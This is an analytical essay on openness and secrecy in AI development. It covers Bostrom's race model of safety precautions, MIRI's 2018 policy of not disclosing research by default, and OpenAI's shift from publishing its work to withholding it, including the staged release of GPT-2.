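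Hibbard answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He said he wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also challenged Alexander on the speed of takeoff, which is the right point to challenge, by appealing to the scale of computing he believed the first human-level AI would need.

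Hibbard later added in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems* that algorithms alone don't help malicious people much, because their AI would also need data about the world, and others could detect them gathering it. This hope was reasonable, but developers have since trained language models mostly on text copied from the internet, and such copying is not easy to notice. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, he proposed that any AI system that communicates with the public online should lose its internet access unless it is totally transparent. This rule would cover chatbots, but a company could keep its most powerful system for internal use, where a loss of control would be just as dangerous.

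Goertzel replied to the critics in a blog post, *Transparent AGI* (2016). He granted that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group than if everyone knew how it worked. But he said the critics were treating the AGI as fixed, when developing it openly or secretly would also affect how robust and beneficial it turned out to be.

Goertzel thought the case for secrecy depended on the kind of design. If AGI needs only one simple trick, there is a reasonable argument for hiding the trick, provided the group that knows it is trustworthy. If AGI has to combine many different components over years of work, employees will change jobs and the secrets will leak. A large and varied community would also have much more to contribute to such a system. He then compared three risks: that a malicious group gets an AGI, that a well-meaning group makes a mistake with one, and that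 a group with narrow commercial or military aims does harm. Openness makes a malicious group more likely to get an AGI, but if it also leads to better AGIs, it reduces the other two risks. Goertzel did not claim to have a conclusive argument, and he denied that the supporters of secrecy had one.

Comparing several risks is better than looking at misuse alone. However, his conclusion depends on the claim that open development produces better AGIs, for which he gave weak evidence. He cited the high quality of big open-source projects such as Linux, and the existence of OpenAI, which later stopped publishing its designs. Relying on a large community is also hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts about combining the work of independent teams. And if openness does make an AGI more robust and intelligent, it will do the same for a malicious group's AGI.

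Large language models fit neither of his two cases very well. Their basic method is public and fairly simple, but developers still gain an advantage from their data, engineering and computing power.

### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom considered which kinds of openness were desirable over different periods. He thought openness was clearly desirable in the short term, because releasing existing techniques lets more people use them at almost no extra cost.

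Over a longer period, a rule that forced everyone to share might reduce investment in research. Voluntary sharing by one laboratory does not change most other companies' incentives, so Bostrom thought it would probably speed up progress, especially in basic research. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in this period, despite military uses and the loss of some jobs.

For the long term, he judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, by making the race to build advanced AI closer, or by involving more people.

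He gave the least weight to speed. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, and openness might speed up safety research less than other research, because people would probably share safety research anyway. But he didn't expect a small increase in openness to change the overall pace by much.

He worried more that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test its controls. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if several rivals are close behind, it may lose the race by waiting. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without controls. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe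 one.

The effect on the political problem is harder to predict. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will end up far ahead and keep all the benefits, but it could also help a small group to win. Bostrom showed this in a note with a simple model. Suppose AGI requires *k* separate ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a given period. A group of ten equally good researchers then has about a 65 percent chance of finding each. If only one idea is needed, the group is 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. If five are needed and everyone works in secret, the advantage is 6.5 to the fifth power, or nearly 12,000. If the first four ideas are published, it falls back to 6.5. So openness favours small groups if the last obstacle is an idea, but favours those who are already rich if it is computing power.

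Some people hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. Bostrom pointed out that developers who share code may all build AIs with the same flaw, and that a balance between AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve human interests.

Bostrom thought the main long-term benefit of open development for the control problem was that it would involve more people. Outsiders can help make an AI both more capable and safer, but he suggested that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get clearer feedback on what a system can do. If so, outside criticism helps safety work more. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than insiders do. The opposite could be true for an exceptionally altruistic group, though he noted that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic.

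These arguments lead to different answers for different kinds of information:

| What the developer discloses | Main effects | Bostrom's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Spreads benefits sooner, but makes the race closer | Good in the near term, dangerous close to advanced AI |
| Data | Much the same, with added concerns about privacy | Much the same, though often less useful to other developers |
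| Safety techniques | Lets other developers use them and outsiders improve them | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Helps society to prepare, but may intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Lets outsiders supervise, and gives rivals less reason to fear losing | Generally good |

Sharing safety techniques differs from sharing science or code because a rival who copies the techniques becomes more careful without necessarily catching up. A developer can share a technique this way only if they can describe it without describing the rest of the system, which Loosemore said he could not do.

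Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later. The world would get the early benefits, and most of what the developer had published would probably have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness. His argument about pausing has a similar weakness, since a leading developer with time to spare may not use it for safety.

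### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an earlier paper Bostrom co-wrote, models the effect of a close race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

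A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by taking enough risks to make up the gap, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its two options are then worth:

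- **Undercutting the leader:** about *s* − *D*, the chance that its own AI succeeds.
- **Letting the leader win:** (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by what that is worth to the second team.

The second team gains by undercutting when *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *D*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

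If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. At that level, the second team's payoff is 0.4 whether or not it undercuts the leader on safety. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the second team would get 0.5 by undercutting and only 0.45 by losing, so it would undercut. If the leader publishes its code and its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

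Enmity matters just as much as the lead. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 would allow complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, merging projects, or sharing technologies and discoveries. Sharing can therefore lower safety by shrinking the lead and raise it by reducing enmity. In the example, publishing cut the lead to a quarter of its former size, so it would also have to cut enmity to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, to keep safety at 0.8. The potential to reduce enmity is one reason to publish goals and plans for sharing the benefits, even if the code stays private.

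### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. Knowing how capable the teams are is different from knowing how to build the AI. For example, a company that publishes its test scores but not its design tells rivals how far ahead it is without necessarily helping them catch up.

In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, the teams tend to be further apart, so skipping precautions is less likely to change who wins.

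If no team knows even its own capability, all *n* teams have the same chance of winning and choose the same level of safety, *s*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* is *µ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or 1 if *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1.

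If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A risky winner is then likely only if all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, however capable they both are.

With an enmity of 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 3 | Five teams, *µ* = 3 |
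|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 16% | 33% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public information is safer than private information when *µ* is 1, but about twice as dangerous when *µ* is 3. At the highest level of enmity, public information is never safer than private. The model therefore supports hiding progress in some races and revealing it in others, so a developer would have to know which kind of race it was in.

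Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Staying ignorant is harder once companies sell their systems and publish test scores. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that hiding capabilities can also make agreements between teams more difficult, because secrecy interferes with trust.

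### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety precautions always slow a team down. Readers questioned this in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion from 2017. One suggested that an AI may need to be safe in some respects just to work well in the real world, which would give teams a selfish reason to take some precautions. Another wanted to add a government regulator to the model. A regulator who could enforce a minimum level of safety would change the result a great deal, because the second team could no longer win by going below that level.

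In the model, teams also know exactly how safe they are. A real team that thinks its safety level is 0.8 may have overlooked something and be at 0.5. The argument for many readers is that they might catch such mistakes, but in the model outsiders never find an error in anyone's design.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much those readers would have to find. Publishing the code raised the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 percent. To bring it back to 20, outside volunteers would have to find and fix the causes of three-quarters of that risk, and the leading team would have to avoid cutting its own precautions further in response. The volunteers would have less risk to remove if the published code were of little use to rivals, or if the second team were too far behind to use it in time.

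## MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default

Hibbard and Goertzel wanted as many outsiders as possible to look for flaws in AGI designs. In November 2018, by contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, decided to share little of its research with outsiders. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in the post *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results" (Soares, 2018). MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety.

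MIRI's policy reversed the usual practice, in which researchers publish a result unless they have a reason not to. Soares still described the aims of the new research, its general approach and the programming language, Haskell. MIRI withheld the technical details, which an outsider would need to test the approach. Soares said he was only explaining how he saw the decision, not giving an argument that should persuade any rational person to make the same one.

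### Deconfusion

MIRI adopted the policy for the sake of a kind of research that Soares called "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He didn't need to be as clever as they were, since people can pass deconfusion on to others.

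Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, so nobody worries that it will take over the world. Some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, even though he is wrong about it, while a chess program with a perfect picture of the chessboard is not. Soares wanted to be able to state the difference precisely before anyone built an AGI.

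MIRI had already published some work of this kind. One example is logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares did not expect engineers to use it. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle.

In the new research, which began in 2017, MIRI pursued the same aim by writing software to test its researchers' intuitions. The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their connections to reduce errors. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. Soares admitted that the alternative would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon, and that for the moment people had to judge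 its value mostly by abstract argument. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble assessing the work even if MIRI had published all of it.

### The fear of advancing capabilities

Soares used two comparisons to explain why alignment research might be dangerous to publish. The first was with interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number so that the user knows how far rounding errors could have shifted the answer. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. He wrote that if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should distribute them as widely as possible.

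Probability theory alone can't sort cat pictures, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If a theory of alignment led to similar discoveries, someone could use it to build a more powerful AI without making that AI safe. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas were of this kind, so he favoured delaying releases, perhaps for a very long time.

This worry is reasonable, but it is hard to say when it should end, because almost any deep idea might lead to another years later. MIRI was already very cautious. Board member Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the work contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. With a standard that strict, researchers could seldom be confident that a result was safe to publish.

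Soares said the worry would be weaker if ordinary deep learning was already close to producing AGI, because there would be little time for MIRI's ideas to change how anyone built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

### Room to think

The other main reason for the policy would hold even if none of the research were dangerous. Soares said that he and MIRI's other researchers had been holding back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. The new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to tell everyone else. Soares thought this had helped even when the original fear turned out to be silly.

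The evidence that privacy helped researchers think freely was their own accounts of their thinking, which are worth something but don't show that they solved more problems. This evidence also supports a narrower policy than the one MIRI adopted, because researchers can think in private and publish the harmless results a few months later. To justify keeping results private by default after that, MIRI needed another reason, such as the fear of advancing capabilities.

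Soares's other reason was that explaining unfinished work takes time and helps readers little. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that the problem was almost always difficulty in writing rather than danger. Soares added that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the research. He compared its current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey it. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce it to a few equations. But Maxwell could do that because he had read Faraday, and physicists might have waited much longer for the equations if Faraday had kept his work private until he had simplified it himself.

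Soares also thought that researchers concentrate better when they aren't imagining how their work will look to strangers, much as some company founders like to work in secret at first. He considered this a minor benefit.

### The reception

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money. It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up other people's work, though this did not worry him much. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He said MIRI could accept these drawbacks now because money was less of a constraint than it had been and it no longer considered outreach its strength.

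MIRI tried to make up for the recruiting problem through personal contact. Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he taught at workshops on AI risk, interviewed engineers, and managed grants for people to spend three months studying machine learning. Most of his technical work was on the undisclosed research.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to end its practice of publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the reporter it seemed useful that someone had done this, "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. He had a practical interest in the result, because OpenAI's charter already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

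Readers on LessWrong were divided. One thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but quite sensible for an organisation that cared only about making progress itself. Another said people who work on preventing biological attacks have the same difficulty, because describing a danger publicly can give someone the idea. A graduate student planning a dissertation on related problems understood MIRI's reasons but feared spending years rediscovering what it already knew. Someone else worried about people who were not yet researchers, such as a student who might join MIRI in five years. That student, the commenter said, learns to think about MIRI's problems by reading its work, and would read even rough notes if MIRI put them online once it was confident they were safe.

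One reader made a more technical criticism, that MIRI was confusing two meanings of "optimization" which the reader thought had little in common. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI sometimes used it that way and sometimes to mean an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Another reader asked what it could mean to design a system for transparency, since any model that recognises cats is bound to be very complicated. MIRI may have had good answers to both. But the readers were pointing out possible confusions in a programme meant to remove confusion. They could do so only because Soares had published a few sentences about his aims, and they might have found more to question if he had published the details.

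### What donors could see

Donors had to judge MIRI mainly by its people and its public work. One LessWrong commenter was content to wait three or four years for MIRI to make some progress and explain it well, and said this was perhaps the main way he judged whether it was getting anywhere. But MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was, as a rule, "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". A donor who was impressed by a public paper could not infer much about the private project that took up most of MIRI's effort.

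MIRI continued to raise money under the policy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky had helped to start, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy therefore gave more than two-thirds of the total. A donor that large can ask for a private explanation before it gives, while a small donor has to trust either the organisation or the large donor. Tallinn had been in a similar position in 2011, when he vouched for the Institute's staff but knew little about their research.

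### Accounts from former staff

Some of the secrecy began before the announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) Taylor said that she and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive, who would introduce people with similar projects. She also said that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that discussing it might bring AGI closer.

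A former colleague who had worked at MIRI over almost the same period agreed that it had begun to keep some research secret, but did not remember any rule against knowing roughly what others were working on. The colleague thought the main concern was the race between DeepMind and OpenAI. Soares replied that this roughly matched his own memory. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. Four years later, all three agreed that there had been secrets but disagreed about how strict the rules were.

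Some readers thought it was absurd for MIRI's researchers to keep secrets from one another, because careful people need to talk to each other to stay ahead of careless ones. Others pointed out that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need for their own work, so that one careless person can't give everything away. Taylor answered that the ban on asking concealed only who had a secret project, and that a rival would learn almost nothing about AI from knowing that. Her alternative was to let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. This seems better, since colleagues could have talked normally while giving away very little.

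If Taylor remembered the rules correctly, they also worked against one of the main benefits that Soares later claimed for secrecy, because researchers can't think aloud with colleagues who aren't supposed to ask about their work. MIRI may have relaxed the rules by 2018, but people still complained that it was too closed internally. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a central organisation could combine sharing with secrecy by being "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and that MIRI had not lived up to its potential to do this.

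In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor (2021) described a conversation in which Soares told her that the pieces needed for AGI were probably already available. He would not say what they were, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She thought this was ridiculous to expect of her. Soares replied that he had not meant to call the claim highly probable, and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. A few more details at the time might have prevented the misunderstanding.

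Taylor's more general complaint was that MIRI withheld the information staff and donors needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. She noted that secret knowledge can still be verified. Mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept their methods secret and used them to win public contests. Deconfusion rarely produces anything to demonstrate in a contest, but MIRI could have let a sceptical outside expert read the work in confidence and say publicly whether it was making progress.

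Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. She counted MIRI's secrecy among several causes, because her job required her to think about frightening possibilities that she often could not discuss. Scott Alexander put most of the blame on a social circle outside MIRI, and Taylor disputed this. Readers can't determine the cause from their posts, but an employer that restricts what people may say about disturbing work should give them somebody they can talk to in confidence. Even government secrecy systems may fail at this. One commenter in the same discussion, who had done classified work for an American company, had the impression that employees could lose their security clearance if they reported a mental health problem, which gave them a reason to hide it.

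### How the undisclosed research went

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as "less concrete progress than we expected". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

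MIRI deserves credit for announcing this at all. Outsiders could not have discovered the failure themselves, and MIRI could have kept reporting steady progress for years.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. Outside readers could have helped answer this question. Other researchers should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but another team might succeed if MIRI only carried the project out badly. Without a description of what MIRI tried, another group could unknowingly repeat its mistakes.

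MIRI kept publishing some of its other work. It thought its most interesting public results of 2020 were Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Kosoy received funding from MIRI but was not an employee, and she said in 2021 that she was not privy to its secrets.

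### The turn to public argument

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and by 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had put policy and communications ahead of research. In 2018 Soares had thought enough other people were doing outreach and MIRI should concentrate on research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. One staff member still thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and recorded a dissent from the new strategy.

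Secrecy makes this new role harder. MIRI wants people to believe that alignment is extremely difficult, and some of the best evidence it could offer is that its own researchers spent several years on a promising approach and failed. But if MIRI withholds the details, a sceptic can reply that the researchers may just have had a bad idea.

Soares and Yudkowsky argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's other recent publications are largely about how governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, and this still seems to be its main subject in 2026. MIRI does not appear to have released the undisclosed research. Bourgon's explanation of the new strategy repeated Soares's verdict on the project but did not describe its methods.

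MIRI may not have much to release. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion wrote that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The dates don't quite match the project that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant a later effort.

### Clark's data

The policy generated some of the data Clark hoped for. It showed that MIRI could still raise millions of dollars a year and hire technical staff while hiding most of its research, at least for two years. There is much less evidence on whether secrecy sped up the research or made the world safer.

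Soares had predicted "a significant net speed-up" from nondisclosure. Two years later he gave up on the project, partly because it was too slow, but it might have been even slower if MIRI had done it in public. The nearest comparison is MIRI's earlier and mostly public research on the foundations of agency, which the employee in the 2025 discussion called a "slam dunk" because it had influenced so many other people's thinking. Influence is a slightly unfair test of the private project, since nobody can be influenced by research they haven't seen. The private project also had a different and probably harder goal, and a different mix of staff.

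The effect on safety is even harder to judge, because outsiders would see the same thing whether or not the policy prevented harm. If the project produced nothing useful, keeping it secret prevented no harm. If it produced an idea that would have helped someone build a dangerous AI, the policy may have been very valuable, but MIRI would have to stay silent about that.

MIRI could have made the experiment more informative without publishing its methods. In 2018 it could have written down what it expected to be able to do by 2020 and published a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would later show that nobody had changed the document, without revealing its contents. When the project ended, it could have released the predictions or shown them to a few independent researchers. Outsiders could then have seen how far the research fell short of MIRI's expectations, though not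 what an open project would have achieved.

The original reason for keeping the work private has probably become weaker. Soares said in 2018 that the danger of advancing capabilities would matter less if deep learning was close to AGI. In a late 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, and the most capable systems still come from deep learning. However, if governments agreed to a long halt, researchers would have much more time to develop alternatives to deep learning, and MIRI's old ideas could become more useful and more dangerous. MIRI could still publish a general account of why the project failed, without any parts it thinks would help someone build an AGI.

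## How OpenAI stopped publishing its designs

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved from openness to secrecy over more than seven years and gave different reasons at different times, whereas MIRI announced its secrecy in a single post. In 2015 OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish their work, but in 2023 it released its most capable model without revealing even the model's size.

### The promise and the email

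OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with the technology investor Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, as co-chairs. In its founding announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with corporate laboratories, which often published papers but let commercial interests guide their research.

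OpenAI encouraged publication but did not require it, and its founders had a rival in mind from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". His email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a LessWrong user compiled after Musk sued the company.

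In another email exchange from the dispute, Musk forwarded his co-founders *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander's essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, which someone had sent him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly, specifying that the unscrupulous developer would have a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

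OpenAI (2024) published this exchange because Musk was now complaining that the company had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation from Sutskever with an ellipsis. VentureBeat quoted the rest of the sentence, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

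The email is good evidence because Sutskever wrote it privately at the time. It shows that at least one founder had a safety reason for secrecy years before OpenAI had anything to sell. It also shows that he valued openness partly as a way to hire people and expected it to end. OpenAI did not mention an end to openness in its public announcement, though this would presumably have mattered to any researcher who turned down a better salary because OpenAI published its work.

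### The charter's forecast

In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. They had announced $1 billion in commitments, but by OpenAI's later account the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Late in 2017 they and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left in February 2018.

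In a charter published that April, OpenAI listed its research papers among the "public goods" it provided and said it still published most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less, although it said elsewhere in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence.

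In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI could keep that promise only if it knew how close the other project was, so its plan for avoiding a race depended on developers disclosing their progress, even if they kept their designs private.

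### GPT-2

The forecast came true within a year. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in a text. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

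On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* and released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for producing text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI quoted the charter's forecast and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

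In May OpenAI also decided to release the versions from smallest to largest, watching what happened after each release, and to share the larger ones early with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters, then corrected them. Synced (2019) reported the last release, which included the code and weights, on 5 November.

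Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found text from each version of GPT-2. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. This showed that the model could be dangerous in principle, at least in the hands of somebody willing to do the extra training.

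OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system might need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the human-written ones, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no one doing it. It might easily have missed some misuse, as it acknowledged, because machine-written text is hard to detect. Even if misuse was rare, no one can tell whether that was because the releases were gradual or because the model wasn't much use to criminals.

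A staged release also depends on nobody leaking the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its maker, Stability AI, let people use it online before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

### How long the secret lasted

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of these groups held back their own largest models. The chip company Nvidia had already trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

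Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who later co-founded the AI company Conjecture, announced that he had rebuilt the full model that OpenAI was withholding and would release his copy. He published his reasons on 6 June, but a week later, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he said he had changed his mind. According to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, he had talked with OpenAI and other researchers in between. The public lost little by his decision, since he found that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. But the decision suggests that a developer can sometimes persuade others to wait, even when it can't stop them.

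In August, without waiting for OpenAI, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. The students had no earlier experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted code from Grover, another group's text generator, and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. On most standard texts it predicted words about as well as OpenAI's model. They reported trying several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers to clarify details, without success. They argued that if students could do this, an "overwhelming number" of others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text.

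OpenAI's delay therefore lasted less than nine months, and someone else released a comparable model after about six. This was roughly as much time as OpenAI had said the delay would provide. The students had also built a substitute for the withheld dataset from the same kind of Reddit links, and in 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Willison (2024) wrote that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

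### Whether the caution was publicity

Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed the announcement, and many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt. The critics' best evidence came from Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, who said that journalists had received early access under an embargo while no researcher he knew had seen the large model.

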